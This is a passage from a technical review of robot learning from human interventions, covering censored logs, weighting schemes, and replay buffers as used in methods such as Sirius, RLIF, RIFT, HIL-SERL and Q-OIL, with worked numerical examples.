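Here $x_i$ is the starting situation, and $T_i$ is the time when the log ends, whether through a fall or a stop. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{T_i > t\}$ is 1 if the log lasts longer than $t$ and 0 otherwise. $G$ is the probability that no stop occurs before $t$.

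Suppose 60 of 100 runs with the same gait would last longer than 40 seconds, but flat batteries end half of all runs before then, regardless of how the robot is walking. Only about 30 logs would pass the 40-second mark. Treating every stop as a fall would give the robot a 30 percent chance of staying up that long, whereas dividing by $G = 0.5$ gives the correct 60 percent. A run whose battery dies after 50 seconds counts fully as a success at 40 seconds, although nobody knows when the robot would have fallen. Even random stops therefore bias the uncorrected estimate, though they do not bias Wang and colleagues' unweighted estimate.

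To reduce the variance, the paper also gives a second version that adds a model of how long trials last. This version remains unbiased if either that model or the model of the original policy is correct, a property statisticians call double robustness. The property doesn't extend to $G$, the model of the interruptions, which has to be correct in both versions.

The paper tests both versions on data from a coffee chain's loyalty programme, where "survival" is the time until a customer's first purchase after an offer. The researchers added artificial cut-offs that depended on income and age. The mean squared error fell from 216.7 with policy ratios alone to 11.8 with both weights, and to 10.7 with the added model. Both versions removed nearly all of the squared bias, which was 213.7 with policy ratios alone, while variance rose only from 3.1 to 10.5 and 6.4 respectively.

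Reweighting assumes that, given the starting situation and the action, the time of the stop is independent of when the robot would have fallen. This may hold for stops caused by batteries, but not when an operator grabs the robot as it starts to topple. Suppose 40 of 100 robots would fall within 40 seconds, the operator catches half of them at the last moment, and there are no other stops. Sixty runs pass the 40-second mark, so treating the stops as falls gives the correct answer of 60 percent. The weighted estimate treats the 20 catches as unrelated interruptions, as if those robots would have gone on to do as well as the others. If the falls are spread evenly over time, that estimate is about 77 percent.

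Reweighting therefore corrects the estimate in the first case but makes it dangerously optimistic in the second. If the log records the reason for each stop, an analyst can reweight to account for the trials ended by flat batteries and count the last-moment catches as falls. The resulting estimate will be slightly pessimistic if some of the caught robots would have regained their balance.

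## Weighting by judged quality when learning from interventions

Robot systems that learn from interventions usually weight their data by how good the designers judge each piece of behaviour to be, and seldom by the probability that it was recorded. For example, an operator's correction may count five times, while the robot's own movements just before it get zero weight. Such weights can produce a better policy, but they do not restore missing data, and a learner that uses them to estimate values can make the same error that deletion causes.

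### What each kind of weight does

Both kinds of weight can enter behaviour cloning in the same way. The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

so a recorded step with a weight of 5 has as much influence as five identical steps. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the records of state $s$, and $\bar w(s,a)$ the average weight of those records. With enough data, the cloned policy is

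$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\,\bar w(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,\bar w(s,b)}.$$

If every weight is $1/p$, where $p$ is the recording probability, this formula gives the mix of actions that a complete log would contain, mistakes included. Designers use quality weights to get a mix that nobody has followed, because they want the robot's behavior to be better than the behavior in its log.

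Inverse probability weighting can increase a record's influence while quality weighting reduces it. Suppose a dataset has lost 90 percent of the swings in which the mug slipped. Inverse probability weighting counts each surviving slip ten times, but quality weighting might give it zero weight because nobody wants the robot to copy it. For estimating the value of a swing, inverse probability weighting gives the correct 1/3, while quality weighting gives 2/3 because it leaves out every slip. For cloning, though, inverse probability weighting only makes the robot swing as often as it did before, while quality weighting makes it swing less.

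### From equal batches to four classes

Quality weights for robot interventions go back at least to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), in which people supervised a simulated arm over the internet. The operator watched a video stream in a browser, held down a smartphone button to take over, and steered the arm by moving the phone. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that people tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as the last stretch before a coffee pod slides into its holder, and hand back control once the robot is through. The timing of a takeover then marks the hard part of the task, and the operator's actions show how to get past it.

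HG-DAgger, an earlier method, trains on the operator's actions and discards the robot's. According to Mandlekar and colleagues, this can change the policy so much between rounds that it makes new mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it. Their alternative, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the robot's steps and fills each training batch with equal numbers of human and robot steps. If a log contains 1,000 human steps and 9,000 robot steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. Training on the robot's steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the situations where the operator made corrections.

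After three rounds of supervision, intervention-weighted regression raised success at threading a rod through a ring from 58 to 87 percent. HG-DAgger reached 75 percent, and training on full demonstrations with the same amount of human control reached 77 percent. On a coffee machine task with three operators, intervention-weighted regression raised success from 52 to 88 percent, and HG-DAgger raised it to 70 percent. The weights account for only part of these gains, because a better policy also collects better data. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained on fixed sets of threading data with and without the equal batches, the batches added 10 points on one set, 7 on another and 1 on the third.

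*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) refined the scheme in a system named Sirius. It starts with a policy cloned from a small set of demonstrations. The robot then does its task while an operator watches and takes over whenever it has made a mistake or is about to make one. Sirius labels every step as demonstration, robot or intervention, then relabels the 15 robot steps before each takeover as "pre-intervention". Those steps last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. While the robot continues to work, a new policy trains on the data collected so far and replaces the old one at the end of the round.

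For each class $c$ with a share $P(c)$ of the data, the designers choose a target share $P^*(c)$, and every step in that class gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Interventions get a target share of one half and pre-intervention steps get zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps fill the rest. For an invented log of 10,000 steps:

| Class | Steps | Target share | Weight in Sirius | Weight with equal batches |
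|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Robot | 6,500 | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Pre-intervention | 500 | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Intervention | 1,000 | 50% | 5 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues derive this formula from importance sampling, and the arithmetic is the same. But an analyst correcting for deletion is trying to recover a distribution that once existed, the trials before any were deleted, whereas the target in Sirius is a design choice. Liu and colleagues took the target share of one half from Mandlekar's team and then tested it on two simulated tasks, where success peaked at that share and fell on either side.

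After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four test tasks, two of which used a real arm to insert gears and pack coffee pods. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on hardware. The operator also had to intervene less with each round. In simulation, success fell when they removed the special weighting for any one class, including the zero weight for pre-intervention steps. The hardware results come from one training run per method, with 32 test trials each, and a single operator supervised each task.

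### What a weight of zero removes

Pre-intervention steps show how the robot got into trouble. If an operator takes over once the mug has slipped, the 15 steps before the takeover include the step from $s_1$ to $s_3$. A value function trained with the same weights would ignore that step and again value the straight swing at 2/3. Unlike deletion, a zero weight can be reversed as long as the steps are stored.

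Cloning also loses information, because the weighted data contain no actions for states that occur only in pre-intervention segments. In those states, the policy has to extrapolate from other states. The operator's corrections begin after the slip, so they do not fill this gap.

The fixed window also assumes a constant reaction time. It removes acceptable behaviour when the operator reacts quickly and leaves most of the mistake in the data when the operator waits to see whether the robot recovers.

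Liu and colleagues also tried implicit Q-learning, a method that learns values, on the data from Sirius, and it did much worse. One reason they give is that the operator rescued every trial, so every trial in the dataset ends in success. If all mugs reach the shelf, the swing and the careful path get about the same value. This is roughly right for the supervised value, but it does not help a robot that will work alone.

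However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to value learning. To imitate Sirius's weights, Liu and colleagues gave the method a reward of 0.25 for each intervention step and −0.25 for each pre-intervention step. Without discounting, an intervention longer than 15 steps earns more reward than the 15 steps before it lose, so a robot could increase its total reward by needing help. A version that rewarded only success performed even worse.

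### The intervention as a penalty

Operators can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) therefore bases its reward only on when the operator intervenes. The step just before an intervention earns −1 and every other step earns 0. A standard off-policy algorithm then trains on all the data, including the operator's actions.

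The steps to which Sirius gives zero weight thus become the main source of information. If half of all swings lead to a takeover and the careful path never does, the swing is worth about −0.5 and the careful path 0, so the robot takes the careful path. These values measure only how often somebody will step in, not the uninterrupted or supervised value of the task.

RLIF needs interventions that track the quality of the robot's behaviour. Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who compares the robot's action with their own, using a reference value function. If their own action is better by more than a margin $\delta$, they step in with a high probability such as 0.95, and otherwise with a probability of 0.05. Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible value $V^*$ by at most

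$$\min\left\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the supervisor's own control, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy picks different actions from the supervisor's. A supervisor with good judgement can therefore still train a good robot even if they control it poorly.

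The simulations bear this out. The scores below come from tasks with very weak supervisors, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100:

| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, timing based on value | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Hand turning a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

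Performance depends heavily on the quality of the judgement. When Luo and colleagues gave the walker's supervisor a reference value function learned from a very poor policy, the score dropped from 103 to 34.

On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres after six rounds, or 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95 percent success. The timing of the operator's interventions was evidently informative enough to learn from, although Teegavarapu and colleagues later found that people respond more to stalled progress than to single bad actions. The RLIF trials lasted at most five seconds, so each intervention came soon after the mistake that prompted it. In a task of several minutes, it would be harder to identify which action led to the intervention.

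### The many ways to avoid a stop

A robot that learns only to avoid interventions can also succeed by leaving the mug on the table. Pronovost and colleagues turned this objection into a theory of emergency stops. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor stops the robot when it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends on that combination. The policy's stop rate is

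$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

If the robot may randomise its actions, the distributions $d$ it can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The stop rate is linear in $d$, so the policies with the lowest rate correspond to a face of this solid, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole side.

The size of the face depends on what the operator stops. If the operator stops every departure from the best behaviour, only the best policy remains, but if the operator stops only one dangerous action in one state, nearly every policy that avoids it remains, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. For example, if an operator stops only fast swings, the careful path and standing still both have a stop rate of zero, although the first is worth 1/2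 and the second is worth nothing.

Some other preference has to decide between them. The algorithm in RLIF favours randomness, so among policies that nobody would stop it prefers the most varied behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues instead start from a prior policy $\pi_0$, typically cloned from demonstrations, and penalise departures from it. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning or RIFT, maximises

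$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\right].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single choice, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$. Suppose that under the prior the robot swings 50 percent of the time, takes the careful path 40 percent and stands still 10 percent, and that the operator stops half of all swings. With $\omega = 0.1$, a robot trained with RIFT swings less than 1 percent of the time, takes the careful path 79 percent and stands still 20 percent. Replacing the prior with an equally strong preference for randomness would make the robot split its time almost equally between the careful path and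 standing still.

RIFT provably does not raise the stop rate above the prior's, but it has no such guarantee for task success. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that if the face contains more than one distribution, no fixed way of choosing among them is best for every possible task. The prior therefore has to supply the information about the task that the stops don't provide. In one test, they used a prior that had itself learned only to avoid stops and succeeded nearly 50 percent of the time, and RIFT left that prior almost unchanged.

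The moon lander that learned to stay away from the ground was trained with RLIF, under a supervisor that stopped fast descents near the ground. RIFT learned to land under the same supervisor. But when the supervisor reacted only to sideways motion or position, some of the RIFT landers crashed, because the stops had not discouraged hitting the ground. In another test, the supervisor also stopped some manoeuvres that an expert pilot would make. RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert and to circle back for a second attempt.

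Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the stops and added errors to them. The lander's success rates, in percent, were:

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and immediate | 62–66 | 99 |
| 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Ignores 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20 | 95 |
| Stops 90% of good trials by mistake | 67 | 91 |
| Stops 99% of good trials by mistake | 59 | 61 |

RLIF's figures varied widely between training runs, so small differences in its column mean little. Missed and mistaken stops affect learning differently. If the supervisor misses a stop with probability $p$, the average penalty only shrinks from 1 to $1-p$. A mistaken stop ends the trial, so the learner never sees what would have come next. Even if such stops are random, they make the late stages of the task rare in the data.

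The supervisor in these experiments was a program rather than a person. In most tests it was built on an optimal policy, which also produced the demonstrations for the prior. Pronovost and colleagues preferred a program because they could control exactly how informative the stops were. Training took 2.5 million steps, which at ten steps a second would mean about 69 hours of uninterrupted supervision. The results support the theory well, but they do not show that a person could train a real robot this way with a reasonable amount of supervision.

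### Judging actions by their estimated advantage

A newer approach scores each action with a learned value function. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the company Physical Intelligence. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robots make coffee, fold laundry and assemble boxes, sometimes alone and sometimes supervised by an operator who can take over. A person labels each trial as a success or failure, and a second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

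The difference between two such predictions shows whether the robot made progress. With a reward of −1 per step, the advantage of what the robot did over the next $N$ steps is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

If the network predicts 100 remaining steps now and 80 ten steps later, the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$. If the later prediction is 120 because the robot has dropped a sleeve, the advantage is −30. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" as an additional input to the policy, and the others get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns by imitation from all the data, including the bad actions, and always receives the positive label when deployed.

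Amin and colleagues chose this method, advantage conditioning, because weighted cloning discards much of the data or gives it very little weight. With unlimited data, a policy given the positive label would behave exactly like one cloned from the positive actions alone, which is weighted cloning with a weight of zero for the rest. Any benefit of conditioning must therefore come from the limits of real data, for instance because the network also learns from failed attempts how cloth moves. In a comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts, a weighted method trained on the same data reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was much slower.

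On varied laundry and espresso tasks, training on both the robots' own trials and the corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A separate test targeted one mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 trials each, all without interventions, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time.

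Amin and colleagues exempt human corrections from the scoring and label them all positive. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but note that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues found many poor corrections even on a simulated arm. The success label can cause a second problem because it applies to the whole trial. When an operator rescues a trial, the robot's earlier mistakes can look like steps towards success, and the value function then drifts towards the supervised value.

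*ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots from the company XPENG and three universities, addresses both problems. The operator wears a VR headset and controls the robot's body and hands through motion capture. Even skilled operators begin a takeover by hesitating, pulling the hands back or getting used to the robot's posture. The team therefore divides each trial with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation phase, and a recovery phase that begins once the operator makes steady progress. The penalty is 1 for every step and 500 for a failure of the robot alone. A takeover also has a penalty of 500, which the team applies at the end of the adaptation phase.

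The penalty keeps the robot's mistakes from being judged good when an operator rescues the attempt, and its placement keeps the operator's fumbling out of the recovery data. The penalty also treats every takeover as a failure, although the robot might have recovered on its own in some cases. In a toaster task, operators usually waited until the robot had failed to insert the bread three to five times, so few of those takeovers were probably mislabeled.

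Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard-wiping task and from 57 to 87 percent on the toaster task. HG-DAgger, which copied every human action, did worse than the original policy on both tasks, plausibly because some takeovers were clumsy, although it had improved Mandlekar and colleagues' simulated arm. The evidence for the exact placement of the penalty is weaker. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with everything else unchanged, lowered success on the whiteboard task from 65 to 50 percent, a difference of three trials out of 20.

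*ROVE* also uses a deliberately optimistic value function. Training penalizes estimates below the observed result more than estimates above it, in a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, so when the same state has led to both good and bad results, the estimate leans toward the good ones. This makes sense if the bad results come from an awkward operator, because the robot need not repeat them. But the method cannot distinguish awkwardness from bad luck. In the mug example, where a swing earns 0 or 2/3 with equal chance, the optimistic estimate is $0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.47$ even with a complete log. An ordinary average would give the same number if someone had deleted 57 percent of the slips. With a ratio beyond 0.75 to 0.25, the swing would score higher than the careful path.

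## Replay: what to store and how often to train on it

A robot that learns while it works usually draws its training samples from a replay buffer, so the buffer's rules select the data a second time, after the interruption has already done so. Let $d(x)$ be how often a kind of transition $x$ happens on the robot, $p(x)$ its recording probability, and $m(x)$ the average number of times the learner trains on a stored copy. Its share of the training samples is then

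$$\frac{d(x)\,p(x)\,m(x)}{\sum_{y} d(y)\,p(y)\,m(y)}.$$

Both $p$ and $m$ distort the data, but $m$ is much easier to correct because a programmer wrote the rule behind it and can calculate its effect. The recording probability $p$ depends on operators' decisions, and their reasons may be unknown.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) separates the choice of what to store from the choice of what to replay. It studies only what to replay and takes the buffer's contents as given. Its baseline, a game-playing program, keeps the last million transitions and samples them uniformly, so it trains on each about eight times. Because $m$ is the same for every transition, this buffer adds no bias until it starts to drop old data.

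### What to store with each transition

A standard buffer entry is a bare transition, which is enough to train on but not enough to correct for interruptions later. Four more fields make the corrections described so far possible:

| Extra field | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Interruption flag | Discarding or counting the interrupted steps |
| Who acted | Computing policy ratios, and leaving out clumsy corrections when cloning |
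| Cause of the interruption | Treating a flat battery differently from a last-moment catch |
| True end or cut | Choosing the right target for the last step |

It also helps to store the action that the robot proposed when the operator overrode it. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps both actions and trains the policy toward the operator's choice and away from the rejected one. It uses only the executed action to estimate values, because nobody knows what the rejected one would have led to.

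In some systems, the only record of who acted is which buffer holds the transition. This is enough for training, but if a buffer mixes demonstrations with rescues, they can't be separated later unless each entry has a label.

### Storing corrections twice

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, on which many later systems build. HIL-SERL keeps a demonstration buffer, which starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and an online buffer for data collected during training. Each training batch draws half its samples from each buffer. When an operator takes over, the operator's steps go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the online buffer.

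Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps, and the robot then trains for 10,000 steps, of which an operator controls 1,000. The demonstration buffer now holds 3,000 steps and the online buffer 10,000. Corrections make up a third of the first and a tenth of the second, so their share of each batch is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{10}$, or 21.7 percent:

| Source | Steps | Share if sampled uniformly | Share in HIL-SERL |
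|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Operator's corrections | 1,000 | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Robot's own steps | 9,000 | 75.0% | 45.0% |

If the corrections went only into the online buffer, their share would be 5 percent. With double storage, the learner trains on a correction $1 + N_{\text{online}}/N_{\text{demo}}$ times as often as on one of the robot's own steps, where $N_{\text{online}}$ and $N_{\text{demo}}$ are the sizes of the two buffers. This factor is 4.3 here, and it grows during training even though the operator steps in less. After 40,000 online steps with 1,500 corrections in total, it is 12.4, and corrections still fill 23 percent of each batch although they make up less than 4 percent of the online steps.

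Sirius gives zero weight to the steps that led to the takeover, but this scheme keeps them, including the one in which the mug slips. It also needn't bias the value estimates. If the estimates are stored in a table, each action's estimate depends only on that action's own outcomes, so training more often on one action than on another changes how fast the estimates improve but not the values they converge to. With a neural network, uneven training can bias the estimates, because the network fits the most frequent samples best.

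Even a table gives wrong estimates if the operator reacts to something the robot can't see. In the wet-handle example, a swing succeeds 90 percent of the time with a dry handle and 74 percent overall. Suppose the robot swings 100 times and the operator adds 20 swings with dry handles. The pooled success rate is then 77 percent. If replay counts each of the operator's swings 4.3 times, the rate rises to 81 percent, which amplifies a selection bias that was already in the log.

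Luo and colleagues warn operators against a related error, long interventions that repeatedly complete the task. These make the learner overestimate values, particularly early in training, and can make training unstable, probably because the network has been trained on few of the robot's own actions in those states and extrapolates from the operator's. They recommend short, specific corrections, frequent at first and rarer as the policy improves. Robots trained this way inserted memory cards, assembled shelves and fitted a timing belt with 100 percent success after one to six hours of training per task. Behaviour cloning on a similar amount of human data averaged about 50 percent. However, HIL-SERL combines many design choices, so these results are weak evidence of how much double storage contributed.

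*OHP-RL* stores each correction once, in the same buffer as the demonstrations, and again draws half of each batch from that buffer. With the numbers above, corrections would fill 16.7 percent of each batch, and each correction would count three times as much as a robot step. *Res-HIL* (2026) stores interventions twice, as HIL-SERL does, but also uses their timing to shape the reward. Neither storage method separates the robot's mistake from the rest of a rescued trial. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that methods assign credit to the wrong actions when they treat all transitions in such a trial alike.

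### Filtering samples by their effect on exploration

More human data in each batch is not always better. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E2HiL*, measured how training samples change a policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. If entropy falls too early, the robot stops exploring and may never find a better solution. For a small training step of size $\eta$, they estimate the change in state $s$ as

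$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log \pi(a \mid s),\; \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage. Making a likely action still more likely lowers the entropy, while reinforcing a good but rare action raises it.

Like HIL-SERL, E2HiL keeps two buffers and draws half of each batch from each one. It then drops the samples in each batch with the smallest 5 percent and the largest 10 percent of estimated effects. Most of the dropped samples come from human interventions, whose average effect in one task was about 50 times that of the robot's own steps. The filter therefore reduces some of the extra influence that interventions get from being stored in both buffers.

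The filter applies only to the policy update. The value network still trains on the whole batch, so it can learn from dropped samples what an action leads to. This makes the filter much safer than deleting the same transitions from the buffer.

On six tasks with one of two robot arms, the filter raised HIL-SERL's average success rate from 66.7 to 84.2 percent and reduced the share of steps under human control from 59.4 to 50.0 percent. In a separate test on inserting a block, neither prioritised replay nor dropping the same number of samples at random did nearly as well. Without the filter, half of each HIL-SERL batch comes from human-only data and 59.4 percent of the other half is under human control, so the robot's own behaviour makes up only about 20 percent of the training samples. A value network trained on them has fairly little evidence about what the robot does alone.

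### Automatic recoveries in the buffer

Operators are expensive, so newer systems automate most of their takeovers. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate how close the robot is to success. The system intervenes when that estimate stagnates or falls over a window of recent steps, but ignores the brief dips that are normal when a gripper makes contact or adjusts its hold. It then searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation and steers the robot to a promising state that the earlier trial went on to reach. The transitions from these recoveries go into the replay buffer.

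Adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL raised average success across five tasks from 81 to 88 percent and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 percent.

An automatic trigger has an advantage for correcting selection bias that Deng and colleagues do not discuss. It depends only on what the system can log, as with a monitor that reacts to recorded speed, so the missing continuation is ignorable. This is hard to establish when a human operator interrupts the trial. But a trigger that always fires in a certain situation leaves no record of what the robot would have done there.

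*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) partly addresses this by scheduling windows without automatic help. Its system learns online when to let the robot's policy act, when to steer the arm back toward a demonstrated path, and when to run a hand-structured program for the task. Without these windows, the system might keep choosing a reliable program and never gather evidence that the policy had improved. It periodically gives the policy control for a fixed window, and lengthens the window after several good results. A result is good if the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Because the windows are scheduled, they are a fairer sample of what the robot does alone than periods when it seemed to need no help. A person can still end a window early for safety.

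All transitions enter the online buffer, and those from automatic help or a human override also enter the demonstration buffer. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 89.7 percent of tests, against 83.7 percent for HIL-SERL, while human control fell from 54.0 to 0.8 percent of steps. The 0.8 percent excludes automatic help, so it doesn't measure how often the robot needed assistance. The demonstration buffer also no longer contains only good human behaviour. Lin and colleagues note that the task program can run to its end without completing the task. Such failures matter little to a learner that estimates values from rewards, but a policy later cloned from that buffer would copy them.

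### What prioritised replay corrects

Schaul and colleagues wanted to train more often on surprising transitions. Their measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the gap between the current estimate for transition $i$ and its new target. With a priority $u_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, the chance of drawing transition $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{u_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k u_k^{\alpha}}.$$

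At $\alpha = 0$ the sampling is uniform, and a larger $\alpha$ concentrates it on large errors. Because this changes the values on which the learner settles, each update also gets an importance weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. At $\beta = 1$ the weight fully cancels the uneven sampling. Schaul and colleagues let $\beta$ reach 1 only at the end of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias does little harm while the policy is still changing. Their method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. The weight formula remains in use, for example in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies it to language models.

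The importance weights restore the distribution in the buffer, which may differ from what happened on the robot. In the example of the 1,000 swings, somebody deleted 90 percent of the slips, leaving 50 slips worth 0 and 500 good swings worth 2/3. If the current estimate is 0.6, the error is 0.6 for a slip and 0.07 for a good swing. With $\alpha = 1$, slips make up 47 percent of the samples, although they are only 9 percent of the buffer. The importance weights bring their influence back to 9 percent, and the estimate settles at 0.606, the same wrong value as with uniform sampling. Recovering the true value of 1/3 still requires the extra weight of 10 on each slip.

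Leaving out the importance weights causes an error that depends on the sizes of the rewards, which are unrelated to the number of deleted trials. Here, it initially brings the slips back to nearly half of the samples, but the priorities change along with the estimate, which settles at 0.51, still just high enough for the robot to swing. In a complete log where only a tenth of swings slip, the same omission gives 0.50 when the true value is 0.60.

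Prioritised replay also makes coding mistakes more harmful. When the log wrongly marks a stop as a true end, the walking robot's target drops from 100 to 1. The error is then 99, and at $\alpha = 0.6$ the learner draws that transition about 16 times as often as one with an error of 1. Schaul and colleagues clipped errors to between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of the mistake but does not correct the target.

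### Time since the last interruption

El Mhamdi and colleagues instead suggest a replay mechanism that more often picks observations from robots that have gone a long time without an interruption. Interruptions can repeatedly push a robot into the same few states, such as a parking position, and a neural network may then overfit those states. They think this mechanism is likely to solve the problem, but they propose it in their concluding remarks as future work, and their theorems do not cover it.

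Suppose each step's sampling weight equals the number of steps since the last interruption. The effect then depends on where the interruptions occur. The average weight is about 250 in an easy part of a task with an interruption every 500 steps, but about 25 in a hard part with one every 50. The learner therefore trains a tenth as often on each step from the hard part, where it most needs to improve. Within each part, the highest weights go to the steps just before the next interruption, which are often the robot's mistakes. Training more on these steps could help a learner that estimates values but would harm one that clones behaviour. HIL-SERL does nearly the opposite by raising the interventions' share of the training samples. An importance weight could cancel the uneven sampling, as in prioritised replay, but it would also cancel most of the protection against overfitting.

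### A bonus that stays where the operator put it

HIL-SERL gives corrections more influence by replaying them more often. Q-OIL, the algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their study of human supervisors, instead samples the buffer uniformly and adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of every step the operator controlled. They had found that corrections are often poor, so they use the bonus to make the robot try what the operator did without forcing it to copy every movement.

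With an ordinary value function, this would reward the wrong behavior. Suppose that in the mug example the operator takes over in $s_3$, after the slip, and the operator's action earns a bonus of 0.5 but can't save the mug. $s_3$ then seems worth 0.5 instead of 0. Ignoring discounting, the swing is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.58$, more than the 1/2 for the careful path. The robot would learn to prefer the swing because dropping the mug brings the operator and the bonus.

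Q-OIL avoids this with two value functions, or critics. The task critic uses only the real reward, and the optimistic critic adds the bonus to the current step but takes all future value from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{intervention}\} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is an action the robot's current policy would choose in $s'$. The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}}$ plus a small term that rewards similarity to the operator's actions. In $s_3$ the robot therefore still tries the operator's action, which has an optimistic value of 0.5. But the swing's future value comes from the task critic, where $s_3$ is worth 0. The swing is therefore worth 1/3, so the robot takes the careful path.

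Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, where a program had to reach a goal with help from a noisy expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every visited cell and the program got stuck, but with two critics the values rose steadily toward the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, the two-critic version's success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

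They also argue that the bonus fades by itself, because interventions become a smaller share of the buffer as the robot improves, but this is only partly convincing. If values are stored in a table, the bonus for an action depends on what share of that action's records came from a person. If the operator made a movement ten times and the robot has since made it 90 times, the average bonus falls to a tenth of its original size. If the robot never makes the movement, the full bonus remains, however large the buffer becomes. A neural network may also extend the bonus to similar actions, as Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge.

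Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL reached the highest success rates with the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 to 12,000 steps. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percent higher than the other methods', with almost 30 percent less human effort.

The team also used it to improve large pretrained policies on a two-armed robot. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with cloning of the corrections, which is what Q-OIL becomes when the bonus is zero:

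| Task | Success, Q-OIL | Success, no bonus | Human control, Q-OIL | Human control, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 | 0% of 30 | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 | 30% of 10 | 10.7% | 23.8% |

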